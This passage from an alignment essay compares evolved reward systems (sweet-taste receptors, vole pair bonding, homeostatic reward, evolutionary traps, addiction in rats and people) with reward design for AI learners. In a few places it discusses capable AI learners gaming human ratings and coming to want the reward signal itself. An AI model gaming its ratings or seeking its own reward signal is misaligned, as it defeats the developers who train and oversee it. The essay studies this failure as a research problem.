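The results on planning depth suggest that engineers will need fewer proxies as their learners improve. This fits experience with games. AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota agents could learn from wins and losses alone, though the Dota agents learned faster with a more detailed reward.

A bad proxy also becomes more dangerous as the learner improves. The argument about digging assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its reward. A weaker learner might never discover that it could dig forever, and its designer would see nothing wrong. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward function at every planning depth. Developers would have to test their rewards again after each large gain in ability. But trying thousands of alternatives, as the researchers did in their small worlds, would take far too much computation with a large model.

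When the only problem is slow learning, engineers can add shaping rewards, which are designed to leave the best policy unchanged and which lose influence as the agent learns. They would not have helped the forgetful bird, which needed its interest in novelty throughout its life. Singh and colleagues still endorse the usual advice to reward what an agent should achieve, not how it should do so. Their best reward functions went against this advice and still worked, but only because an extensive search had found them.

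In animals that could not understand reproduction, a desire for fitness would probably have lowered fitness. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that AI training cannot produce a desire for the training objective in a system that understands it, whether or not fitness was ever a target. But the results also suggest why human goals moved further from fitness as people's abilities grew, since rewards that work well for a limited learner may work badly for a more capable one.

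Apart from the learner's limits, engineers use proxies because they often can't measure what they want directly. Selection acts on actual reproduction, whether or not anyone measures it. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a designer who has one reward function for judging the agent's behaviour and can choose another to guide it. A developer who wants a kind or honest system usually lacks a reward function for judging its behaviour and has to rely on people's ratings. A more capable learner can find more ways to game those ratings.

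## How evolution has altered and repaired reward systems

A proxy that served an animal's ancestors can become useless when its diet or surroundings change. Biologists can trace some of the changes that followed in genes, receptors and brain circuits. Sweet taste is one of the clearest examples, because researchers know which genes encode its receptor.

### Losing sweetness and getting it back

In most mammals, the sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, each with its own gene. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traces cats' indifference to a defect in the T1R2 gene. The cat's T1R3 gene looks normal and is active in its taste buds, but its T1R2 gene is missing 247 letters of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and 247 is not a multiple of three, so a cell would misread everything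 after the gap and soon reach a stop signal. The researchers found no trace of the T1R2 protein in cats' taste buds.

Six other house cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same gap in the gene, so these species probably inherited it from a common ancestor. Dogs have an intact gene and like sugar. An animal that eats only meat gains little from detecting sugar, so selection would no longer remove mutations that break the gene. But Li and colleagues could not tell whether the gene broke before or after the cats' ancestors stopped eating plants. If it broke first, the loss may have helped make them strict carnivores.

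Similar losses in other animals make diet a more convincing explanation. According to *A Matter of Taste*, several groups of carnivores independently lost a working T1R2 gene. In a comparison of 42 bat species described in *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*, the gene had changed little except in three species of vampire bat, which live on blood. However, the ferret and the Canadian otter eat meat and still have an intact gene, so animals can keep a taste they no longer need.

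Birds lost T1R2 too. *The avian taste system* links this to their descent from meat-eating dinosaurs, which had no essential need for carbohydrates. The loss became a handicap for any bird that could have lived on nectar. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) found that hummingbirds detect sugar with a modified version of the receptor for umami, the savoury taste of amino acids. The receptor's responses also matched what captive and wild hummingbirds chose to drink.

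To date the change, researchers reconstructed the receptors of extinct birds from the genes of living ones. *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* reports that the receptor of the last common ancestor of all hummingbirds responded strongly to sugar, but the receptor of the earlier ancestor they shared with swifts did not. The two groups separated at least 42 million years ago, and hummingbirds could taste sugar by 22 million years ago.

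In both cats and hummingbirds, evolution changed what the animal could detect. This may not have required much change to the brain's reward circuits. Cats could still have circuits that would make sweetness pleasant, but no working receptor to activate them. If savoury tastes already encouraged the hummingbirds' ancestors to eat, a receptor that also responded to sugar would have made nectar attractive at once. Neither possibility is certain, because these studies examined receptors and behaviour rather than reward circuits.

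### Voles that stay together

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and both parents look after the pups. Their close relatives, meadow voles, do not form such pairs. Much of the research on this difference concerns two hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin, which also carry signals in the brain.

Meadow voles have very few V1a vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward. In 2004, Lim, Wang and colleagues reported in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* that raising the activity of the receptor's gene there gave meadow voles a stronger preference for their partners.

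This shows that one gene can have a large effect, but not that natural selection produced pair bonding the same way. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* found that the vast majority of the genes it examined differed in activity between unmated prairie and meadow voles. Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, also found that differences in social behaviour between males were only weakly related to the density of V1a receptors and were not heritable, so selection could not act on them.

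The evidence for oxytocin's role in pair bonding once looked stronger. As *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts, infusing oxytocin into the brains of female prairie voles made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. Many researchers concluded that the voles need the oxytocin receptor to bond.

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues tested whether voles need the receptor to form attachments by disabling its gene in three lines of voles. Each animal lived with a member of the opposite sex for a week and then had a choice between its partner and a stranger. Males and females in all three lines still spent more time huddling with their partners. Mothers without the receptor also raised some pups, though these were fewer and lighter than normal. In mice,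 mothers without the receptor cannot release milk, so all their pups die.

The drugs in the earlier experiments may also have affected other receptors. Alternatively, a vole that lacks the receptor from conception may be able to develop another way to bond, unlike an adult whose receptors suddenly stop working. Berendzen and colleagues saw no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. A later study, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that females without the receptor were less friendly when they first investigated an unfamiliar male but still grew more affectionate toward their partners.

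The receptor therefore seems to be one of several things that support the bond. This makes the reward system robust but harder to copy. Someone who rebuilt only the best-known part might get a weak version of the behaviour or none at all, and someone who removed one part to test its role might wrongly conclude that it had none.

### When more is worse

Water is good for a thirsty rat and harmful in excess, so a reward of 1 for every sip would eventually make the rat ill. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a reward that avoids this. They assume that the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as water, glucose and temperature. An animal's drive is its distance from these set points, and

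reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose a rat is 6 units short of water and takes three drinks of 3 units each. The simplest measure of its drive is its distance from the right amount of water. Another is the square of that distance, which makes large shortages count for more.

| | Distance from set point | Reward if drive is the distance | Reward if drive is the distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
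| First drink | 6 → 3 | 3 | 36 − 9 = 27 |
| Second drink | 3 → 0 | 3 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Third drink | 0 → 3 too much | −3 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

On either measure, the rat does best to stop after two drinks. The squared version also makes water more rewarding to a thirstier rat, as it seems to be in experiments.

For several needs, the formula raises each distance to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. Keramati and Gutkin find that it fits animal behaviour if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need gives the squared distance in the table. If the rat is also 6 units short of food, the drive is √(6⁴ + 3⁴), or about 37.1, before its second drink and √(6⁴), or 36, afterwards. The drink therefore brings a reward of about 1.1 instead of 9. An urgent need makes other rewards less attractive, much as hunger reduces interest in sex.

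This reward also removes a loophole. A rat with a fixed reward for drinking might earn more by making itself thirsty so that it could drink again. Under the formula, a rat that dries out by 3 units and then recovers receives −9 followed by 9. If it discounts the later reward by a factor of 0.9, the total is −0.9. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the body starts and ends, so a dangerous detour would not lower it.

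The proof doesn't show that brains use this formula. The formula suits water and warmth better than curiosity, which has no obvious set point. But a similar rule could explain why the rats approached a lever for salt as soon as their bodies needed salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt.

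### A second check on sugar

An animal cannot wait for a meal to reach its blood before learning whether the meal was good. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce its drive. They describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that put the same amount directly into the stomach. Water delivered by either route was equally effective at making the animals stop. The signal that reinforced drinking was therefore different from the one that stopped it.

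On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste makes the estimate too high. But mice have a source of information besides taste. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) offered mice a bottle of glucose solution and a bottle of artificial sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both, but by 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the glucose bottle. So did mice that had no sweet receptors and couldn't taste the difference.

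The signal travels from the gut along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice still preferred both sugar and sweetener to water, but they no longer learned to prefer sugar to sweetener. The gut signal therefore adds to the reward for a sweet taste without replacing it. This may be why rats can go on liking saccharin for months when they have no sugar to compare it with.

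The second check is also a proxy for usable energy. Mice came to prefer a modified form of glucose that the gut detects but the body cannot use for energy. Fructose contains usable energy, but it did not activate the pathway or create the preference.

In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) identified cells in the gut lining that distinguish sugar from sweetener. These cells signal the vagus nerve about both, but use a different chemical messenger for each. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a similar pathway for fat.

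Mice may have a third check. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, they much preferred flavours paired with real glucose in the stomach to flavours paired with the unusable form. When the researchers infused each form into the vein that leads from the gut to the liver, only real glucose raised dopamine. *Learning of food preferences* points out that in several studies, cutting the vagus below the diaphragm did not stop animals from learning to prefer flavours paired with glucose, and this third check could help explain why.

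Adding checks works best when they fail in different cases. Suppose taste and the gut each wrongly accept 10% of worthless foods. Only 1% of worthless foods will pass both checks if the errors are independent, but 10% will still pass if both checks accept the same ones.

### Learning from one bad meal

Some mistakes are too dangerous to learn from by ordinary trial and error. Keramati and Gutkin show that their reward can keep a learner that moves in small steps away from extremes. Their simulated animal started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. A long run of wrong steps was unlikely by chance, and each wrong step made the animal less likely to repeat it.

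Poison doesn't give such gradual warnings, and the illness may begin hours after the meal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the weight given to an illness one hour away would have more than 160 zeros after the decimal point, so the illness would have almost no effect on the value of the food. The animal has also seen, heard and smelled many other things in the meantime, and any of them could be the cause.

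Rats deal with this through a special kind of learning. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They later made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Other experiments showed that a single illness can create an aversion, even when it comes hours after the taste.

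This narrows the search for a cause by building in the assumption that food causes sickness. The assumption is often wrong. A person who catches a stomach virus after eating oysters may find oysters disgusting for years, although they were harmless. But wrongly giving up one food usually harms an animal much less than eating the same poison twice.

### Getting used to things

Habituation is a gradual decline in the response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A bird that flees from a scarecrow on the first day may feed beside it a week later. This saves time and energy, but puts the bird at risk if it mistakes a farmer for the scarecrow. Repetition also reduces the appeal of pleasant things. People who cannot eat any more pasta often still want dessert, because appetite falls most for the food they have just eaten. This favours a varied diet over one dominated by a single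 food.

The body can also learn to counteract a disturbance before it arrives. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received an injection of alcohol after the same cue every day. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in response to the cue, which kept their temperature near normal only when alcohol followed.

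### One design or several

The lamprey is a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about half a billion years ago. Its basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, have the same main pathways as those of mammals and also receive dopamine. Early vertebrates most likely already had this arrangement, and their descendants kept it. According to Chen and Macosko, the ancestor of all vertebrates also had a pallium, the region that became the cortex in mammals.

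The tens of thousands of living vertebrate species are therefore closer to one example of a reward-learning system than to tens of thousands. The design may have lasted because it is very good, or because so much else in the brain came to depend on it that any large change was fatal. Evolution seems to have changed the steering side more freely. Chen and Macosko say that learning structures have kept similar numbers of cell types over evolutionary time, whereas even the midbrain, an old and stable region, has gained new types fairly recently.

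Insects are a more distant comparison. In a fruit fly's mushroom body, each smell activates a small set of cells. Dopamine neurons that respond to rewards or punishments then change the connections from those cells to others that promote approach or avoidance. Much of this learning weakens connections. When sugar follows a smell, for example, the connections that lead the fly to avoid that smell become weaker. Vertebrates also use dopamine to change connections that guide action, but in the striatum it often strengthens them.

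Biologists disagree about how much of this resemblance comes from a common ancestor. Dopamine is older than the split between insects and vertebrates. Some biologists think the mushroom body and the pallium evolved from the same structure in an ancient worm-like animal, because similar genes are active as the two develop. Others think insects and vertebrates evolved complex learning centres separately from simpler shared parts. If the centres did evolve separately, the resemblance is stronger evidence that this kind of solution suits learning from reward.

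The same caution applies to smaller changes. Cats, vampire bats and the ancestor of birds lost the sweet receptor separately, so they count as three cases. Domestic cats, tigers and cheetahs share one broken gene, so together they make up only one of those cases.

### What the survivors leave out

All of these repairs come from lineages that survived. Suppose a sweet poison spreads through the habitats of 1,000 species, and 10 evolve a defence in time while the rest die out. A biologist who later studied the surviving species would find a defence in every one, just as if all 1,000 had adapted. Fossils could show that many species had disappeared, but hardly ever that a faulty reward was the cause.

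The record therefore shows that evolution can repair a reward function without starting again, but not how often it succeeds. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose populations before a new problem arose and follow all of them, including those that died out.

An engineer can't infer from the number of repairs in living animals how many an artificial reward system will need. For sugar alone, a mouse has a sweet taste, satiety, at least one check after swallowing and the ability to learn from illness. An engineer might need fewer corrections, because evolution has no foresight and can only modify what already exists, and each intermediate version has to keep the animal alive. The ancestors of hummingbirds had lost the T1R2 gene and could not deliberately restore it, whereas a programmer can restore deleted code in seconds or test a correction in simulation before using it.

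There are also reasons to expect more. Selection acted on many variants across whole populations and only had to protect mice from foods they came across. Mice cannot manufacture a form of glucose that fools their own guts, but people can, and a capable artificial learner might be able to do something similar with its own reward.

The number of repairs needed also depends on how each one affects the remaining loopholes. If every repair closes half of them and opens none, seven repairs leave less than 1%. If each repair opens as many loopholes as it closes, no number of repairs will be enough. Nobody could record these effects during evolution, but developers could measure them in their own systems by logging every failure before and after each change.

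## Where evolved rewards still go wrong, and how often

Animals that died out because of a faulty reward left few traces, but rewards also fail in living animals. Researchers can study these failures directly and, at least in principle, count how many animals avoid them. The proportion matters because a reward that misleads one animal in a thousand is much less worrying than one that misleads nearly all.

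Evolved rewards fail in at least three ways. An animal may respond to something that only resembles what the reward is for, as a rat does with saccharin. A drug or an electric current may produce the reward signal in the brain without any food or mate. Or the animal may get what the reward is for, such as sugar or sex, in surroundings where that no longer helps it survive or reproduce.

### Beetles on beer bottles

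*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. The biologists noticed one on a discarded bottle and later set out four bottles on open ground. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists removed them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) adds that one male held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

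Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in small bumps. The bottles were also large and golden brown, with bumps near the base, and Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and the light reflected by the bumps triggered the males' sexual behaviour. The bottles were dry, so beer was not the attraction. The bottle was a supernormal stimulus, an object that exaggerates the features an inborn response depends on and can trigger it more strongly than the real thing. In similar experiments, the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds would try to sit on giant dummy eggs instead of their own.

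Biologists call such a case an evolutionary trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* explains that a cue that once led to good decisions stops doing so, often because people have suddenly changed the environment. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) reviews many examples, and ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps* reproduces some of them. In one, an albatross died from eating floating plastic. In another, mayflies laid eggs on a shop window because it reflected polarised light, which they use to find water.

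These examples show that a crude cue can fail badly, but not how often it does. Gwynne and Rentz's count doesn't include males that flew past the bottles and found females. It is also unclear whether reward was involved, since a male might reflexively mount anything with the right colour and shine.

Robertson warned in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that many studies cited as evidence of animals choosing bad habitats may be weak. To show that birds are choosing a bad habitat by nesting beside a road, for example, a study must show both that they raise few chicks there and that they prefer the roadside to better places that are available. Otherwise, they might be nesting there only because the woods are full.

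The harm a mistake does varies too. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne said he had never heard of a female making this kind of mating error. Sperm takes little to produce, so such an error usually does a male little harm, while females invest much more in reproduction. But the bottles were unusually dangerous, because ants dragged beetles off them and left the remains of many on the ground.

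Learning can correct some of these errors. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, animals often respond to something new with rules that worked before. They can improve on those rules if they survive and can detect that the result differs from what they needed. Mice given both sugar and sweetener learned to prefer the sugar within two days because their guts could detect the difference, but a beetle trying to mate with a bottle may get no such signal.

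### Getting the signal directly

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats turn on a brief current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although it gave them no food or water. In later experiments, some rats that could eat for only a short time each day spent that time pressing for current instead, and starved.

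More recent methods can target the neurons that respond to a particular reward. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, researchers activated neurons that had responded when rats spent time with young rats. The rats would work for this stimulation alone, so even a reward that normally depends on company can be produced without it.

Addictive drugs also act on these circuits directly. Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argued in 1997 that pure drugs, and fast ways of taking them such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. The drugs give the brain a false signal that something good for fitness has happened. Chewing coca leaves delivers a little cocaine slowly, but injecting cocaine delivers a large dose within seconds.

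A drug might also prevent the brain from learning how good the drug is. With juice, the prediction error shrinks to 0 as the animal learns to expect it. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that cocaine adds dopamine that no prediction can cancel. If this leaves an error of at least 0.5 after every dose, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the drug's learned value by at least 0.05 each time. After 1,000 doses, that value would be at least 50, compared with 1 for a drop of juice. In this model, anyone who kept taking cocaine would eventually prefer it to everything else.

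Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, so patients take levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or drugs that activate dopamine receptors. Although patients start these drugs as treatment rather than for pleasure, some begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. Others take far more of their medicine than they need, despite severe side effects. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of patients overuse their medicine in this way. The estimate excludes compulsive gambling and shopping, so the total share of patients with some compulsive behaviour could be higher.

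### Real rewards with different results

Sometimes the cue is accurate but its consequences have changed. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which use day length to time their migration. The plants they eat grow according to temperature, and climate change has brought the growing season out of step with the migration, so day length still indicates the date but no longer predicts when there will be food.

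The human appetite for sugar and fat can also go wrong. These foods supply real calories, and stored fat would have helped our ancestors survive the next shortage. When no shortage comes, the same appetite can lead to obesity. But appetite alone doesn't determine the result. Obesity is several times as common in the United States as in Japan, although both countries have plenty of food and their people presumably have similar inborn tastes. Prices, portion sizes and eating habits must account for much of the difference.

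Contraception has changed the consequences of sex even more. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to a little over two now, according to United Nations estimates. In more than half of countries, the average is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady without migration. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the great-grandchildren's generation would be about 36% as large as the original.

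Birth rates have fallen for other reasons besides contraception. More children now survive, and many women have education and work that they would have to give up or postpone to have a large family. In parts of Europe, the decline began long before modern contraceptives. It is a failure only by the standard of natural selection, and what it means for AI depends on the arguments about which process corresponds to training. A couple who enjoy sex and don't want children get no signal that anything has gone wrong, so experience gives them no reason to change.

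### How many drug users become dependent

Surveys give much better counts of how often evolved rewards go wrong with drugs than biologists have for beetles. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) uses a large national survey of US adults to estimate how many users of each drug become dependent.

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
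|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent, but most people who use nicotine do. About 70% of the cocaine users who will ever become dependent do so in their first ten years of use, compared with less than a quarter of the nicotine users. A study that stopped after ten years would have found about the same risk of dependence for both drugs.

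Other surveys give different figures. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) found that about a third of tobacco smokers had become dependent, as had about 15% of drinkers and of people who used other drugs. They counted only people who had already become dependent, though some of the young people surveyed might still do so, whereas the lifetime figures in the table try to include future cases.

*Conditional probabilities of substance use disorders and associated risk factors* (2018) estimated that 50.4% of stimulant users and 46.6% of opioid users in Australia would develop a substance use disorder. This category is broader than dependence and can include less severe problems, but more than a small minority of people who take these drugs get into trouble.

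Surveys can also miss the worst cases, because they leave out people who have died from a drug. But dependence is often temporary. Cantin and colleagues cite a study by Lee Robins of US soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of whom had become physically dependent. About 90% stopped when they returned home and did not start again. Heroin was cheap in Vietnam and there was little else to make life bearable, whereas at home they had other things to do.

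### Rats with something else to choose

In most addiction experiments, an animal can either take the drug or do nothing. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* reports that the vast majority of animals reject drugs when they have more options. Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between saccharin and cocaine, and 94% preferred saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, made no difference. Rats still preferred saccharin when it arrived as late as 18 seconds after they pressed the lever.

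The researchers also gave 11 rats access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. Their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days with saccharin also available, none of these rats still preferred cocaine.

Cantin and colleagues later combined five years of such experiments from the same laboratory. Only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine to saccharin, and even among the heaviest users the share stayed below 15%. This is hard to reconcile with Redish's model, in which every dose should make cocaine more attractive. However, three of the rats that preferred cocaine kept choosing it over sugar even when they were hungry, so the drug seems to have overridden their need for food.

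When the number of presses required for each reward kept rising, rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for saccharin before giving up, which at first seemed to contradict the other results. *Sugar addiction* similarly concludes that animals seem less motivated to get sugar than to get cocaine or heroin. But cocaine is a stimulant, and repeated doses build up and make a rat more active. When Cantin and colleagues added a ten-minute pause after each reward, rats worked equally hard for both. When the same rats had to choose between the two, they still took saccharin. In another group, rats chose the two equally often only when saccharin required about eight times as many presses as cocaine.

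Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so a rat that chooses it over cocaine is still choosing a false reward. Social contact is a better test of whether rats prefer a real reward to a drug. In the experiments in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), by Marco Venniro and colleagues, rats could press one lever for a drug or another to open a door to a second rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

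Choosing company also seemed to keep later craving from growing. When the researchers took methamphetamine away, rats pressed its lever more on day 15 than on day 1, with the average for males rising from about 15 presses to 35. Rats that had given up the drug for company showed no increase. But company offered less protection when the rats had to wait for it or when the researchers punished them for choosing it. Many people with addictions face both problems, because rebuilding a friendship takes time and the friend may be angry.

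The result doesn't extend to every drug. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to a short visit with a cagemate. In another experiment, rats chose alcohol about 96% of the time, even after weeks of living alone. Rats of the same strain usually choose saccharin over alcohol, so whether they resist a drug depends on both the drug and the alternative.

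A nondrug reward can even complement drug use. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes rats that could work for cocaine or for breaks from an unpleasant task. One typical rat took the two in almost the same proportions even when the relative amount of work they required changed fourfold, so it seemed to want them together.

### Refusing a reward in advance

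The rats had tried both rewards before choosing, but some people refuse a drug they have never taken because they expect they would crave it afterwards. According to Byrnes's account of learned values, they can refuse because the drug has not yet changed the values they use to judge it.

Suppose a woman values an ordinary evening with her family at 3. She has never taken heroin, so its effect has a learned value of 0 for her. She knows what addiction does to people, and she values that prospect at −4. An evening with heroin is therefore worth −4 to her, and she stays with her family.

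Now suppose she gets a similar opioid after an operation. Each dose brings a reward of 10, and her learning rate is 0.5.

| Doses so far | Learned value of the effect | Value after counting the risk of addiction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | Family |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Family |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | Drug |

After two doses she chooses the drug, although she knows as much about addiction as before. Her values stayed the same only as long as they led her to avoid the reward. This could explain why someone who sensibly avoids heroin can still become addicted to a prescribed painkiller.

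Foresight would have the opposite effect in a learner that chose whatever it predicted would bring the most reward. Such a learner would count the 10 from the beginning, value the drug at 10 − 4 = 6 and seek it out. The effect of foresight therefore depends on whether the learner judges the future by its present values or by the reward it expects to receive.

This protection may be fragile. A learner that wants a button pressed because pressing it brings reward might come to understand the wire behind the button and start to want the signal in the wire. Byrnes counters that understanding how a drug works does not make anyone addicted to it. Plenty of well-informed people do refuse drugs, but they may also fear arrest or the disapproval of people they love, and an artificial learner might have no equivalent of either fear. Surveys of drug users leave out everyone who refused, so we can't use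 them to estimate how many people foresight protects.

### Repairs from outside

Many animals escape a trap only when people remove it. KUNC reports that hummingbirds died on electric fences because they mistook the red insulators for flowers, until the manufacturer changed the insulators' colour. Some hotels turn off their lights when sea turtles come ashore to lay eggs, because turtles follow moonlight back to the sea. The makers of the beer bottles also removed the bumps, although it may be only a rumour that they did it for the beetles.

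People can also try to repair their own reward systems. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. In a small randomised trial published in 2025, people with alcohol use disorder who took semaglutide reported less craving than those who took a placebo. They also drank less on drinking days, but did not drink on fewer days. The trial was too small and short to show whether the benefit lasts.

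Chen and Macosko suggest why one medication might affect so many parts of an addiction. Hundreds of groups of cells in the steering subsystem have receptors for the hormone GLP-1, which influence the immediate reward from an addictive drug, aversion to it and the urge to return to it. Receptors in the learning subsystem affect craving and the response to places and objects a person associates with the drug. A doctor can therefore adjust much of the system without knowing each of its rules, but only because evolution connected so many circuits to the same hormone.

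This kind of repair also depends on the patient's cooperation. Someone with an addiction may ask for treatment because they still care about their family or their health. If they valued nothing except the drug, they would have no reason to take a medicine that made the drug less rewarding.

### What changes with intelligence

Misleading cues should fool more intelligent learners less often, as long as they discover their mistakes and survive them. A person who picks up a wax apple quickly learns not to eat it. But knowledge doesn't always remove the reward, since sweetener still tastes sweet to someone who knows it has no calories. Intelligent learners can also design more effective misleading cues for one another. For example, food companies employ many people to make snacks harder to resist.

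Intelligence makes it easier to access the reward signal directly. Chemists had to purify cocaine, and surgeons had to put an electrode in the right place. But intelligence also helps people foresee addiction, avoid it and develop treatments. The survey figures combine these effects in people, so they can't be used to measure each one separately. The rats' choices show that other rewards can compete with a drug even when no foresight is involved.

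Rewards whose consequences have changed are the clearest case of a failure that gets worse. People created the contraceptives and cheap food that changed these consequences, and becoming more intelligent would not by itself make them want more children. They may try to reduce obesity because they care about their health, but hardly anyone cares about inclusive fitness in the same way.

All of this is fairly weak evidence of a general trend. Humans are the only species that has invented contraception or injected itself with drugs, and they differ from beetles and rats in much more than intelligence. Differences between people don't settle the question either. Drug users with less education are more likely to become dependent, but they also tend to have less money and may have fewer other rewards to choose from. The simulated birds provide a cleaner comparison because the researchers changed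 only how far ahead they planned, but those birds could not alter their world or reach their own reward signal.

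## Whether human social motives could be copied into a machine

The reward system that leaves people vulnerable to drugs and junk food also produces people who return a lost wallet when nobody would know if they kept it. Byrnes's safety argument for copying the brain starts from people like this:

1. Some people are kind even when kindness doesn't pay.
2. They became kind while learning from rewards that their genes built in.
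3. So at least one reward function can lead to kindness.
4. A machine that learned in a similar way from similar rewards could also become kind.

This is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible without showing how to find it. In his own version, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. If people can't, he thinks we are doomed whatever we build.

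### What human kindness proves

There is good evidence that people sometimes give when they have nothing to gain. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and can share it with an anonymous stranger, and many players do. But some care more about how they look than about the stranger. In a 2006 study by Jason Dana and colleagues, about a third of players accepted $9 to leave a $10 game on the condition that the stranger never heard about it. A player who cared only about money would have kept all $10, and one who cared about the stranger would have stayed and shared.

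It is hard to say how much the human reward function contributes to kindness. People learn Portuguese under that reward function, but nothing in it refers to Portuguese. Kindness might similarly come mostly from parents, stories and laws. Kind people show that a human reward function, brain, body and upbringing can together produce kindness, but the same reward function might not produce it when combined with a different brain, body or upbringing.

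In a comment on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says he usually prefers to explain personality differences between adults from the same culture by the strength of their innate drives rather than by their childhoods, mainly because of heritability studies. But those studies mostly compare people who all grew up among other people. Genes could explain much of the difference in their personalities even if all of them needed that company to develop social motives.

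The move from people to machines is the weakest step. Byrnes warns that the same drives may lead to different behaviour in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

### Sympathy and approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposed a circuit, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that could produce both a wish to be liked and compassion, such as a person might feel on seeing a friend fall and hurt his knee.

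1. Inborn detectors in Nadia's brainstem respond to Tom's face, voice or way of moving. They switch on a signal that she is thinking about a person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from the state of her own body. Any feeling that her cortex now represents is probably one she associates with Tom, such as pain.
3. One of Byrnes's thought assessors, trained on Nadia's own bad feelings, responds to the pattern for pain in her cortex.
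4. Because the signal for a person is on, her steering subsystem treats the bad feeling as Tom's. Since he is a friend, she gets a negative reward.

As in the spider example, Nadia's genes don't need to contain a concept of Tom or of knees.

Two other things affect the reward. One is whether Nadia's brain classes Tom as a friend or an enemy, and the other is how important he seems to her, which Byrnes thinks her level of physiological arousal tracks. Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but a simple one shows how these could combine:

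reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent feeling

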